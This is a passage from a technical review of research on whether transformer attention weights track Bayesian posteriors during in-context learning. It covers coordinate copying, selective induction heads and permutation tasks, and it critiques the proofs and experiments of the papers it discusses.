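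The proof assumes that the label's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of its parts. This is possible when the entries are +1 and −1, because the sum then determines how many parts are +1, but it isn't possible for real numbers in general. For example, 0.7 is both 0.3 + 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.5, but if the embeddings of these four numbers are nearly orthogonal, the two pairs of embeddings can't have the same sum. So the label's embedding would have to encode which numbers make up the sum, which is most of what the model is supposed to infer.

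Deflation can also go wrong on entries of +1 and −1, because each label token subtracts the coordinate that it chose itself, using only the examples up to that point. A case with four coordinates and the true pair (2, 3) shows the problem:

| Example | Input | Label | Choice in round 1 | Coordinates that match in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2, 4 |
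| 3 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A label of 0 contains both a 1 and a −1, so all four coordinates tie after the first two examples. If ties go to the lowest number, the first two label tokens select coordinate 1. The third example is evidence against coordinate 1, so its label token selects coordinate 2. Attention only runs backwards, so the first two label tokens can't use the third example to change their selection. When the third label token averages the results of the second round, coordinate 4 scores highest, at 0.243 compared with 0.195 for coordinate 3. The network returns (2, 4), which conflicts with example 3, although (2, 3) is the only pair that fits all three examples. Scoring whole sets of coordinates would avoid the problem, but the lists would need a slot for every possible set, which means 120 slots for three coordinates out of ten.

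### Inputs that are a single token

The construction above needs one token per coordinate. Abernethy and colleagues sketch another for models that receive each input as a single token, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues. Its depth grows with the logarithm of m because it finds the index of a matching coordinate one binary digit at a time, so a thousand coordinates take about ten layers.

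The input token holds the embeddings of all m entries side by side. In the first layer, the label token's score for the input token is the total similarity between the label and those entries whose coordinate number starts with a 1 in binary. If any of these entries matches, the score is high and the label token attends to the input token. Otherwise it attends to itself, so the token it attends to gives the first digit. The feed-forward network then discards the coordinates with the other first digit, and the next layer tests the second digit. Small errors accumulate because the score is a sum of up to m similarities, and under the paper's bounds, τ must be more than 2m for the test to be reliable.

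The search returns one coordinate for each example, which works if each label matches only one entry, as it almost surely does with Gaussian inputs. With entries of +1 and −1, several entries can match the label, and the search can discard the true coordinate. In the running example, the numbers 1 to 5 are 001, 010, 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The labels match coordinates 3, 4 and 5 in the first example, 2, 3 and 5 in the second, and 1, 3 and 4 in the third. If the search reads the digits from the left and chooses 1 whenever a remaining match has one, it returns coordinates 5, 5 and 4. Averaging over the examples then favors coordinate 5, though only coordinate 3 fits all of them. Reading the digits from the right happens to return coordinate 3 every time.

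In this format, no attention weight corresponds to a single coordinate, so a model could perfectly track which hypotheses still fit the examples (the version space) without any head that splits its weight evenly over them.

### How many examples are enough?

Abernethy and colleagues also bound the number of examples. For an expected error of at most 2ε on a new input, it is enough to have a number of examples of order

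s log(m/ε) / ε

The argument applies to any method that returns a hypothesis consistent with all the examples, regardless of the network's details. Take s = 1, and consider a wrong coordinate that differs from the label by more than ε on a fraction r of inputs. The probability that it fits n independent examples to within ε is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). There are fewer than m wrong coordinates, so the probability that any coordinate with an error rate of r or more fits all the examples is at most m·e^(−rn). This is below δ once n exceeds log(m/δ)/r. Setting both r and δ to ε gives a threshold of log(m/ε)/ε examples.

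For five coordinates and ε = 0.1, this calculation gives about 39 examples, and the constants in the paper's proof raise the number to about 260. With random inputs of +1 and −1, it takes only about 3.5 examples on average to identify the true coordinate. The bound is much larger because it must hold for every distribution of inputs, including those where a wrong coordinate nearly always equals the true one. If two coordinates differ on only 10% of inputs, it takes ten examples on average to see them differ. When the entries are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, every wrong coordinate disagrees with the label half the time, so the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of m and no longer includes the factor of 1/ε.

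The bound assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the examples and the new input are drawn independently from one distribution. It also assumes that a wrong prediction has an error of at most 1, which isn't true for Gaussian inputs. The general task has at most mˢ hypotheses, and the logarithm of that number, s log m, gives the bound its factor of s. But if each coordinate can be off by 1, the sum can be off by s, and keeping the expected error at 2ε then requires another factor of s in the number of examples. The last step of the published proof replaces ε with ε/s to account for this but leaves the number of examples unchanged. As written, the proof supports a bound of order s² log(ms/ε)/ε.

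## What did trained transformers do on the coordinate-copying task?

Abernethy and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinate-copying task and compared the attention weights with their construction. They have good evidence that a head in the last layer eventually attends to the true coordinate, but much more limited evidence, mostly from a single prompt, that it splits its weight evenly before then.

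### Models, training and tests

Each model had eight layers, twice as many as the construction needs, with one attention head per layer and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. After the last layer, a small network turned the vector at the prediction token into a single number. Training minimized the squared error of that number, averaged over all the examples in the prompt.

Training lasted 8,000 epochs of 100 batches, with 64 prompts per batch, or 51.2 million prompts in total. Abernethy and colleagues trained one model on Gaussian inputs, one on inputs of +1 and −1, and one on an equal mixture of the two. They do not report repeat runs with different random starting weights.

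Most of the test plots average over 64 prompts of five examples each. All 64 prompts share one true coordinate, because otherwise the average would mix attention to different tokens. Each plot therefore covers only one of the five hypotheses. The shared coordinate is 1 for Gaussian inputs and apparently 3 for inputs of +1 and −1, although the text of the 2024 version gives coordinate 1 for both.

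### Prediction error

On Gaussian inputs, the mixture-trained model's loss fell to zero after one example, which is the best any method could do.

On inputs of +1 and −1, the loss was higher over the first three or four examples. Abernethy and colleagues write that it drops to zero as soon as the examples determine the function. This can be true of individual prompts but not of the average, because four examples don't always identify the coordinate. Even a perfect model would have an average squared error of about 0.12 on the last prediction. The paper does not compare the measured loss with the lowest achievable loss. That comparison would be most useful after one example, where a model that picks one of the coordinates that fit should have twice the error of a model that weights them equally.

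### The last layer

At layer 8, the prediction token attends to the coordinates of its own input. On Gaussian inputs, its attention concentrates on the true coordinate from the second example onwards. For instance, token 10 in the second example attends to token 6, which holds coordinate 1. On inputs of +1 and −1, attention is more spread out across the coordinates for the first few examples, then concentrates on the true one.

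These averages fit an even split, but they would also fit a head that put all its weight on one surviving coordinate, chosen at random in each prompt. To distinguish the two, Abernethy and colleagues plotted the attention of the mixture-trained model on a single prompt with entries of +1 and −1. The prompt starts with the same input and label as the running example, (1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and −1, which leave coordinates 3, 4 and 5. (The paper misprints the second entry as 2. It must be 1, because −1 would match the label and leave four coordinates.) At the next prediction token, the head spread its weight uniformly over tokens 8, 9 and 10, which hold those three coordinates.

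This observation supports the account of the construction in the paper's main text and conflicts with the argmax in its appendix. But the prompt is a weak test of whether the head follows the version space, for three reasons:

- Tokens 8, 9 and 10 are also the three most recent tokens. A head that attended to nearby tokens whenever the answer was uncertain would produce the same weights. A prompt that left coordinates 1, 3 and 5 would have ruled this out.
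- The model had seen only one label. At that point, the version space is simply the set of coordinates that match the latest label, so the plot can't show whether the model combines evidence from several examples.
- The situation was very familiar from training. If half of the training prompts had entries of +1 and −1, the model saw this first example followed by any particular second input about 15,000 times. It could have learned suitable weights for each such case separately.

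Abernethy and colleagues also remark that, in their experiments, attention moves to the true coordinate at the earliest example where it can be identified. This is a stronger claim, because one example is rarely enough and the model would usually have to combine several. However, they don't say how many prompts they checked or how concentrated the attention weight was. The remark also covers only the point at which one hypothesis is left, not how the head divides its weight between two remaining hypotheses, or among three that are not next to each other.

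### Attention to earlier labels

In layer 6, the prediction token attends to the label tokens of the earlier examples (tokens 5, 11, 17 and so on). In the construction, label tokens attend to one another in the second layer to combine the evidence. Abernethy and colleagues expect that layer 6 has the same role in the trained model.

The two patterns differ in that the trained model's prediction token attends to the labels. This could work just as well. Suppose earlier layers have given each label token a list of the coordinates that match it. The prediction token can then average these lists itself, and a later layer can use the average to choose among the coordinates of the current input. This takes three attention layers instead of four. But the attention weights show only which tokens the head reads from, and the experiments did not examine what information it copies.

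The 2023 version of the paper presents the pattern without qualification, but the 2024 version adds that it was observed only when the label copied one of five coordinates. Even on that task, the pattern was harder to interpret in the model trained only on Gaussian inputs.

The Gaussian result fits their interpretation, because a model that can identify the coordinate from one example doesn't need to combine several. The results on harder tasks fit less well. When the label is a sum of three coordinates and the entries are +1 and −1, the model needs to combine examples, but the researchers found no layer with a similar pattern. Those models may combine the evidence in a way that isn't visible in any single layer's attention.

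### Labels that are sums of three coordinates

The experiments on sums appear only in the 2024 version. Abernethy and colleagues trained models on an equal mixture of Gaussian inputs and inputs of +1 and −1, with either five or ten coordinates. In the ten-coordinate test, the label was the sum of the fifth, eighth and tenth coordinates. The last layer again attended mainly to those three coordinates, with weights that "deviate slightly" from an even split.

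In this task, the weights should be equal once the model has identified the function, because all three coordinates are part of it. A head that gives each coordinate a weight of 1/3 copies their average, and the rest of the network can multiply by three to get the label. In the copying task, by contrast, an even split over several coordinates reflects uncertainty about the function.

While several hypotheses still fit, the best attention weights for a sum are usually uneven. For example, if the input is (1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and the label is −1, the true set must contain one of the first two coordinates and two of the last three. That leaves six equally likely sets. Coordinates 1 and 2 each belong to three of them, and coordinates 3, 4 and 5 to four. The best guess for the next label is the sum of the new input's entries, each multiplied by the probability that its coordinate is in the true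 set. A head that copies a third of this guess needs weights of about 0.17 on each of the first two coordinates and 0.22 on each of the others.

So a head could follow the posterior exactly in this task without splitting its weight evenly over the surviving coordinates. The averaged plots can't show whether the trained models did this, and the paper has no single-prompt plot for sums.

### Testing on a different kind of input

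Abernethy and colleagues also tested the models that had been trained on only one kind of input on the other kind:

| Training inputs | Test on Gaussian inputs | Test on +1 and −1 | Layer 6 attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Zero loss after one example | Loss falls as the examples identify the coordinate | On earlier labels |
| +1 and −1 only | As good as the mixture-trained model | Very similar to the mixture-trained model | On earlier labels |
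| Gaussian only | Learns from one example | Poor | Harder to interpret |

The second model's success on Gaussian inputs is surprising, as the authors note. Training on +1 and −1 does not require a general test of whether two numbers are equal. For example, the model could multiply each entry by the label, which gives 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. This shortcut fails on Gaussian inputs. If the label is 0.5, an entry of 2 gives a product of 1, while the true entry gives only 0.25. After one Gaussian example, choosing the coordinate with the largest product would find the true one only about 39% of the time.

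To reach zero loss, the model must have learned something closer to a real comparison, even though its training didn't require one. Memorizing training cases could not have produced zero loss, because the model had seen only the numbers +1 and −1 in training. This makes memorization a less likely explanation for the other findings, although the single-prompt plot comes from a different model.

Transformers often fail when the test data differ from the training data. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports tests on nonlinear functions of ten inputs, with either rescaled labels or inputs from a wider range than in training. Transformers that predicted well on the training distribution could fail these tests, even in settings where classical estimators generalize exactly.

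### Why did the Gaussian-trained model fail?

The model trained only on Gaussian inputs performed poorly on inputs of +1 and −1, although its last-layer attention resembled that of the other two models. Abernethy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still distinguish the true coordinate, and conjecture that the problem lies in how it applies the hypothesis. In training, it could always apply a hypothesis after the first example, but when the entries are +1 and −1, one example rarely identifies the right hypothesis.

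They did not test this conjecture. In a simple version of it, the model picks a coordinate that matches the first label and never changes its choice. It would pick the true coordinate about 39% of the time, and its expected squared error would stay at about 1.2 on every later prediction. That is worse than always guessing 0, which has an error of 1.

Relatedly, the model may never have learned to combine examples. Any one Gaussian example identifies the coordinate, so a model that used only the latest label would have had essentially no training loss after the first prediction. The unclear pattern at layer 6 is consistent with this.

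The resemblance in last-layer attention doesn't rule out either explanation, because the plots are averages. Suppose the head splits its weight evenly over the coordinates that match the latest label and ignores earlier labels. The true coordinate always matches, so it would get an average weight of about 0.39, compared with 0.15 for each of the others, and an averaged plot would still have a clear peak there. The main difference would be the height of the peak, which would stay at about 0.39 for this head but rise to about 0.88 after four examples for a head that followed the version space. The paper describes the plots as similar but gives no numbers for the peaks.

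### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments in 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up is *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), which uses Markov chains (here, random sequences in which each token depends on an earlier one). The model has to infer from the prompt which earlier position matters. Like the coordinate-copying work, the paper constructs a transformer by hand, in this case with three attention layers, and finds that trained models have the same attention patterns as the construction. It also runs the constructed transformer and shows that it performs as well as trained ones. Abernethy and colleagues do not report this check for their construction. Transformers with only two attention layers and no feed-forward networks could not solve the Markov chain task.

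Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, studied a different inference problem. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token represents a cause with two possible values, and each of the other two matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the group's alphabet. When the cause has not yet appeared, the model has to infer it from the other tokens. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer models with 4,051 parameters each, using 15 random seeds for each of three conditions.

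In these models, the belief about the cause appears in the residual stream after attention, and the final normalization step turns it into an approximate posterior. When Mohammadpour and Franke altered this representation, the models' predictions changed in line with Bayes' rule. Small transformers can therefore track a posterior that doesn't appear in their attention weights, even when there are very few hypotheses.

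## What happens when examples make a hypothesis likelier without ruling others out?

In the Markov chain task in *Selective Induction Heads*, as with noisy labels, the evidence makes some hypotheses more likely than others without ruling any out. Each hypothesis still corresponds to a position in the prompt, so we can again compare attention weights with the posterior.

Each sequence in this task has a lag k, and each token depends only on the token k steps before it. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each possible next token. The table is the same for every sequence, so a model can store it in its weights. The lag changes at random between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the prompt. If the table contains no zeros, every sequence is possible under every lag.

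A model could instead ignore lags and count how often each token follows each combination of recent tokens. With five symbols and a longest lag of 3, it would have to estimate 5⁴ = 625 probabilities from a single sequence, which takes far more data than choosing among three lags.

The paper's title refers to a simpler circuit, the induction head. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, an ordinary induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and copies it, so that A B … A continues with B. This requires another head in an earlier layer to give each token a copy of the one before it. A selective induction head copies the token at a distance determined by the evidence in the prompt.

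### An example with two lags

Suppose a sequence has two symbols, A and B, and a true lag of either 1 or 2, with equal prior probability. Each token repeats the token at the true lag with probability 0.8 and differs with probability 0.2. The sequence is A B A A B A B A, and scoring starts at token 3, the first with a predecessor at both lags.

| Token | Probability under lag 1 | Probability under lag 2 | Summed log, lag 1 | Summed log, lag 2 | Posterior of lag 2 |
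|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.61 | −0.22 | 0.80 |
| 4: A | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.83 | −1.83 | 0.50 |
| 5: B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.44 | −3.44 | 0.50 |
| 6: A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −5.05 | −3.67 | 0.80 |
| 7: B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −6.66 | −3.89 | 0.94 |
| 8: A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −8.27 | −4.11 | 0.98 |

The last column is the softmax of the two sums, which is the posterior given by Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. Unlike a version space, the posterior can return to an earlier value, as it does when token 4 cancels the evidence from token 3.

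Token 5 provides no evidence because both of its possible predecessors are A. For the same reason, the weights on the two lags don't affect the prediction of token 5. Chedid gives the general rule that a hypothesis's posterior weight affects the prediction only to the extent that the hypotheses' predictions differ.

The speed of learning also depends on which lag is true. The two preceding tokens differ half the time if the lag is 2 but only 20% of the time if it is 1, so evidence accumulates 2.5 times more slowly when the lag is 1.

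### How three attention layers select a lag

*Selective Induction Heads* constructs a transformer without feed-forward networks. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps the layers' results separate.

**Layer 1 scores each transition.** Every token attends to its possible predecessors, one for each candidate lag. The attention score is the logarithm of the transition probability from that predecessor to the current token, and a large positional term excludes all other tokens. The softmax undoes the logarithm and divides by the total. The weight that token i gives to its predecessor at lag k is therefore

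p̃ᵢₖ = P(xᵢ₋ₖ → xᵢ) / Σₘ P(xᵢ₋ₘ → xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the candidate lags. In the example, token 3 gives 0.2 to lag 1 and 0.8 to lag 2, while token 5 gives 0.5 to each. The head's output records these normalized scores in numbered slots, one for each position in the sequence.

**Layer 2 combines the scores.** The slots are numbered by position, not by lag, so slot 9 holds the lag-1 score of token 10 but the lag-2 score of token 11. Averaging those two tokens would mix evidence for different lags. To avoid this, the construction uses one head per lag and spaces out the tokens that each head averages. With lags 1, 2 and 3 and a sequence of ten tokens, one head averages tokens 4, 7 and 10, another averages 6 and 9, and the third averages 5 and 8. Together they cover every transition.

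**Layer 3 selects a token and copies it.** To predict the next token, the head at the current position attends to the tokens that would be its predecessors. For lag 1 this is the current token itself, and for lag 2 it is the one before. If s̄ₖ is the average of the normalized scores for lag k, the attention weights are, for a reasonably long sequence,

weight on lag k = exp(βs̄ₖ) / Σₘ exp(βs̄ₘ)

The head copies the tokens in these proportions, and the output layer applies the transition table to the result. When β is large, nearly all the weight goes to the lag with the highest average, and the model predicts as if that lag were certain.

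The number of heads in layer 2 depends on the set of lags. Lags 1, 3 and 4 need four heads in this design, because the gap at 2 doesn't free up any usable slots. A single head can run the same procedure for any set of consecutive lags, but for three lags it uses only about a third of the transitions. With two lags, one head loses no evidence, because the third layer can give one candidate token the evidence from some transitions and the other candidate the evidence from the rest. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, which includes all the evidence.

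### How the scores differ from exact Bayesian ones

The exact posterior sums log-likelihoods, whereas the construction averages normalized probabilities.

Normalizing limits how much a single token can count. If one of two lags makes a token R times as probable as the other does, the exact log-odds change by log R, but the normalized scores differ by only (R − 1)/(R + 1). These values are 1.39 and 0.6 for R = 4, and 4.6 and 0.98 for R = 100. A token that is nearly impossible under one lag should almost eliminate that lag, but in the construction, two tokens that each favor the lag by a factor of 4 can outweigh that token.

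Because of the averaging, the best β grows with the length of the sequence, as in the coordinate-copying construction. In the two-symbol example, every informative token has R = 4, so normalizing does no harm, and the construction gives the exact posterior if β is 2.3 times the number of transitions scored. This β is about 14 after six transitions and 291 after 126, so any fixed β is right at only one length.

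With β = 100, that length is 43 transitions. In a shorter sequence, the weights are too extreme. After token 3, the head puts almost all its weight on lag 2, although the posterior probability of lag 2 is only 0.8. After tokens 4 and 5, the two averages are tied, so the head splits its weight evenly, as the exact posterior does. After token 6, all the weight returns to lag 2.

Committing to one lag early makes predictions worse. After token 3, the next token is probably A under lag 1 and probably B under lag 2. Posterior weighting gives A a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, whereas a head committed to lag 2 gives it 0.2. The commitment raises the expected cross-entropy loss by 0.04, and the next token in this sequence is A.

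A head with a large β therefore comes close to maximum-likelihood selection, which uses only the lag that makes the sequence most probable. This agrees with posterior weighting on long sequences, where the posterior puts nearly all its weight on one lag, but not early in a sequence, when the posterior is still spread over several lags.

### Does the highest score belong to the true lag?

In a very long sequence, the construction finds the true lag if that lag has the highest expected normalized score. It is not obvious that it does, because the construction doesn't use likelihoods. *Selective Induction Heads* claims that the true lag has the highest expected score, and proves this when there are only two lags and when the tokens at the candidate lags are independent of one another.

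The two-lag proof comes down to a short calculation. Let P(y) be the probability of next token y given the token at the true lag, and Q(y) the probability that the table assigns to y given the token at the other lag. The true lag's expected lead is

½ Σ (P(y) − Q(y))² / (P(y) + Q(y))

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. This is never negative, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. In the two-symbol example, it is 0.36 whenever the two preceding tokens differ.

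If the claim holds, the asymptotic result follows under some further conditions. The chain must be irreducible (it can reach every symbol from every other) and aperiodic (it does not cycle with a fixed period), so that the average scores converge to their expected values. The model must have the correct transition table, and the true lag must be among the candidates. The true lag must also have a strictly higher expected score than every other lag, because the general claim allows ties. For large β, the attention weights then converge to the same choice as maximum likelihood.

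For three or more dependent lags, the support for the claim is experimental. The researchers sampled 12 lags between 1 and 30, along with 1,000 transition tables for ten symbols. For each combination of lag and table, they generated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens each. The true lag had the highest average score in every case.

### What the trained models did

The researchers then trained three-layer attention-only transformers on 128-token sequences with five symbols. Some had the same architecture as the construction, and others were standard transformers with embeddings of 64 or 128 numbers. At each position, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's prediction. They set β to 100 in the constructed models.

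| Candidate lags | Layer 2 heads in the construction | Trained models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | As good as maximum likelihood |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 | As good as maximum likelihood |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | As good as maximum likelihood |
| 1, 3 | 1 | Closer to posterior weighting on short sequences |

The number of heads mattered about as much as the construction suggests. With five lags, predictions improved as the researchers added heads to layer 2, but only up to five heads. When limited to one head, though, the trained models did better than the one-head construction, so they must combine the evidence more efficiently, in a way the researchers could not interpret. Adding layers beyond the third made no difference. With lags 1, 2 and 3, two-layer models failed in all four configurations tested, which had one or three heads in each layer.

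The attention maps of the trained models closely resemble those of the construction in layers 1 and 3. In layer 1, the attention scores follow the logarithms of the transition table. In layer 3, the head attends to the token at the true lag. The researchers trained models on lags 1, 2 and 3 and tested them on sequences with each lag, and the head's attention moved to the matching position every time. This is a better test than the single prompt that Abernethy and colleagues used to show an even split, because a fixed preference for recent tokens could not make the attention move with the lag. Layer 2 is less similar, with diagonal stripes like those in the construction but arranged somewhat differently.

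*Selective Induction Heads* concludes from the maps that trained models learn a large β and so put nearly all their weight on one lag. The maps alone are weak evidence for this, because a head that weighted lags by their posterior probability would look the same on a long sequence, except possibly in the first few rows. In the two-symbol example with a true lag of 2, the log-odds average about 8 after 20 transitions, so such a head would give the wrong lag a weight of about 0.0002.

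The prediction errors on short sequences suggest that models trained on three or more lags rely only on the most likely lag, while models trained on two lags still give some weight to the other. If so, most of the trained models perform below the optimum early in a sequence.

One possible reason is that the same β applies at every position. Later tokens need a large β because the average scores of different lags can be close together, but a large β makes the weights too extreme for earlier tokens. D'Angelo and Flammarion avoided this compromise in their follow-up by training only on the last token of each sequence.

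### Can the weights equal the posterior?

A different construction gives the exact posterior. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied prompts made up of several short sequences. Each position in a sequence depends on one earlier position, called its parent. The parents are chosen at random but are the same for all sequences in a prompt. The hypotheses for a position are all the positions before it, any of which could be its parent.

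Their transformer has two layers. In the first, each head copies the token at the same position in a different example sequence, so ten examples need ten heads. Each position in the final sequence then carries a list of the tokens that appeared there in the examples. In the second layer, the attention score between a position and a possible parent is the sum of the log transition probabilities between corresponding entries in their lists. This sum is the log-likelihood, and the softmax turns it into the posterior. Because the model adds up the evidence without averaging it or normalizing it for each example, the weights are right for any number of examples.

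Trained models came close to this solution. Wei and colleagues compared the learned matrix that determines the second layer's scores with the logarithms of the transition table. They applied a softmax to each column before comparing, because adding a constant to a column changes the scores of all possible parents equally and so has no effect. In a model with 20 symbols, the average error per column was 0.028. The models' loss on identifying the parent approached that of exact Bayesian inference during training but stayed slightly above it.

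The match depends on the tokens being discrete. When the tokens were continuous vectors, the exact log-likelihood included a squared-length term that this kind of attention score cannot represent. The trained models then did noticeably worse than exact inference when there were few examples, but the gap nearly closed at around 20 examples.

Wei and colleagues add that a small modification of their construction would also work for the lag task. The number of heads can explain how this fits with the finding that two-layer models fail at that task. The construction needs about one first-layer head for each transition it uses, which means more than a hundred heads for a sequence of 128 tokens. The two-layer models that failed had at most three per layer.

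Models can also learn to adjust how sharply they select. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), each token depends on the two before it, and the model has to estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt. A head can do this by attending to earlier occurrences of the same two tokens. With the sharpness parameter β fixed at 100, the head used only exact matches, which are rare in a short sequence, and its predictions were poor. When β varied with sequence length, partial matches also contributed, and the predictions came close to the Bayesian optimum. Trained transformers behaved the same way.

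Weights can be spread out for reasons other than uncertainty. In D'Angelo and Flammarion's task, each token's lag is drawn at random, in proportions that vary between sequences. The best weights estimate those proportions, so they stay spread out however long the sequence is. Equal weights on two lags after a thousand tokens can mean that the sequence uses both lags equally often. On sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens, three-layer models performed as well as a simple one-step estimate of the proportions, which is near the optimum for short sequences but not for long ones. Five-layer models performed about as well as a two-step estimate.

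## Does attention also narrow down permutations and whole classes of functions?

Small transformers can narrow down permutations and some classes of functions, making nearly exact Bayesian predictions. It is much less clear whether their attention weights show this narrowing, because most hypotheses in these tasks are not represented by a token in the prompt. In the most closely examined model of this kind, some heads attend to the answers that the examples have ruled out.

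### Learning a random permutation

In a permutation of 20 symbols, no two inputs share an output. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts that list inputs, each followed by its output. Each prompt uses a new random permutation, and the model predicts every output from the pairs before it.

Before the kth output, the prompt has shown k − 1 pairs, and (21 − k)! permutations fit them. Of these, (20 − k)! send the next input to any particular unused output, so each unused output has probability 1/(21 − k) and each used output has probability 0. The entropy of this distribution is log₂(21 − k) bits.

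| Output to predict | Permutations that fit | Unused outputs | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 | 4.32 |
| 11th | 3,628,800 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 16th | 120 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 19th | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The prompts end with the 19th input, when two permutations still fit the examples. A model therefore can't identify the true permutation before its last prediction, so the task tests only how it spreads its probability over the permutations that still fit.

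The transformer has six layers with six heads each, and 2.67 million parameters. On 2,000 new permutations, its average entropy error was about 0.003 bits. Agarwal and colleagues say this is smaller than single-precision rounding noise. It is actually several orders of magnitude larger, but the match is still very close. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a figure of 0.007 bits.

It is unclear whether inputs repeat within the test prompts. Agarwal and colleagues write that they never do, but also describe test prompts in which the entropy drops to nearly zero when an input repeats. For a repeated input, the model can look up the earlier pair and copy its output, which is a different skill from elimination.

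### Is attention necessary?

The researchers trained a plain feed-forward network of about the same size on the same task. Its error was 1.85 bits, and its entropy hardly changed over the prompt.

A network that ignored the prompt would do exactly this badly. It would give each output a probability of 1/20, so its entropy would be 4.32 bits at every position. If the inputs are drawn independently, so that some repeat, the average gap from the exact entropy over 19 predictions is 1.85 bits. If they never repeat, the gap is 1.11 bits. The test prompts therefore probably contained repeats.

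The current version of the paper adds two other architectures without attention, an LSTM and Mamba, and both had errors of about 0.01 bits on permutations. An early version had concluded that attention is necessary for this kind of inference. An LSTM reads the prompt one token at a time and stores what it needs in a memory of fixed size. Mamba works similarly, but what its memory keeps depends more on the current token. The feed-forward network evidently failed because it couldn't carry information forward from earlier tokens, and attention is only one way to do that. For permutations, a model has to remember only which of the 20 outputs have occurred, as long as inputs don't repeat.

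### Inside the permutation model

Agarwal and colleagues propose that the transformer's first layer gives each hypothesis its own direction, the middle layers eliminate hypotheses, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise.

The paper's evidence for the first stage comes from the keys in layer 0, the first layer. The keys of different symbols are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.05, compared with 0.08 for random vectors. This lets a query match one symbol without also matching the others. The difference is modest because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly at right angles.

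They also removed attention heads one at a time. Removing one head in layer 0, which they call the "hypothesis-frame head", did far more damage than removing any other. This shows that later layers depend on the head, but not what the head contributes. For example, a head that gave each output token a copy of its input would also be indispensable for handling repeated inputs, but it would represent no hypotheses.

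Removing any whole layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold, though a tenfold increase from 0.003 bits is still only 0.03 bits. Each ablation also removed the layer's feed-forward network, so the results don't isolate the contribution of attention.

To separate the roles of attention and feed-forward blocks, Agarwal and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a quantity from the residual stream. They trained each probe to predict the exact entropy from the residual stream just before an attention or feed-forward block, then applied the same probe just after it. The probe's error fell most across feed-forward blocks. They conclude that feed-forward networks do most of the numerical updating, while attention mainly moves information to where it is needed.

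This evidence is weaker than it looks. The plot's caption describes both positive and negative changes as improvements, so it is unclear which direction is better. Also, if inputs don't repeat, the exact entropy depends only on how many pairs the model has seen, so a probe could predict it from the token's position without any information about which outputs remain.

### Why attention settles before the predictions do

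Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, the attention maps barely changed, but the predictions kept improving, mostly late in the prompt where few outputs remain. Over the same period, the outputs of the attention heads spread out along a curve ordered by entropy. (This could again be an ordering by position.)

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, explain this pattern by working out how training changes a single head. Let αᵢⱼ be the attention weight from token i to token j, sᵢⱼ the corresponding score, and vⱼ the value vector of token j. Let uᵢ be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the head's output at token i. Then

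∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ − Σₖ αᵢₖ uᵢ·vₖ)

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

In the first formula, training raises a token's score if its value vector reduces the loss more than the attention-weighted average does, and lowers the score if the value vector does worse than that average. The second formula doesn't compare tokens with the average.

Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 1/2 each, and uᵢ·vⱼ is −0.2 for both. The bracket is then zero, so their scores stop changing. Each value vector still receives a gradient of uᵢ/2 from this position, so the content that the head copies can keep improving until the error is gone, even after the weights have settled.

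The derivation covers one head in one layer, without a residual stream or normalization, so it shows that attention could settle first but not that it must in a deep model. The accompanying simulation adds little support. The researchers trained such a head to predict a Markov chain with eight symbols. When they made the learning rate for value vectors ten times larger, the head needed about 430 steps to match the loss that ordinary training reached after 1,000. But that loss was 2.06, and guessing uniformly among eight symbols gives ln 8, or about 2.08, so the head with ordinary training had barely learned anything.

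### Does attention land on the feasible outputs?

Agarwal and colleagues' claim about the middle and late layers comes closest to the even-split pattern. In layer 0, each query aligns with many keys. They report that by layer 5, the last layer, attention "concentrates sharply on the remaining feasible hypothesis keys".

It is hard to see which keys could represent the remaining hypotheses. A head can attend only to tokens in the prompt, while the feasible outputs are the symbols that have not yet appeared as labels. Suppose the function is a permutation of the five symbols A to E, the examples map A to C and B to E, and the query is D. The feasible outputs are A, B and D. These symbols occur in the prompt only as inputs, and no token represents the hypothesis that D maps to A.

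Earlier in the same prompt, even this coincidence is absent. When the prompt has shown only that A goes to C and the next input is B, the feasible outputs are A, B, D and E, but D and E have not appeared yet. In the 20-symbol task, 19 outputs are feasible before the second label, and on average only about two of them are in the prompt. Before the tenth label, 11 are feasible and about half are in the prompt. This assumes that inputs and outputs share the same tokens. If they have separate tokens, no feasible output is ever in the prompt. So for most of the prompt, a head could not divide its weight evenly over the feasible outputs even if that were useful.

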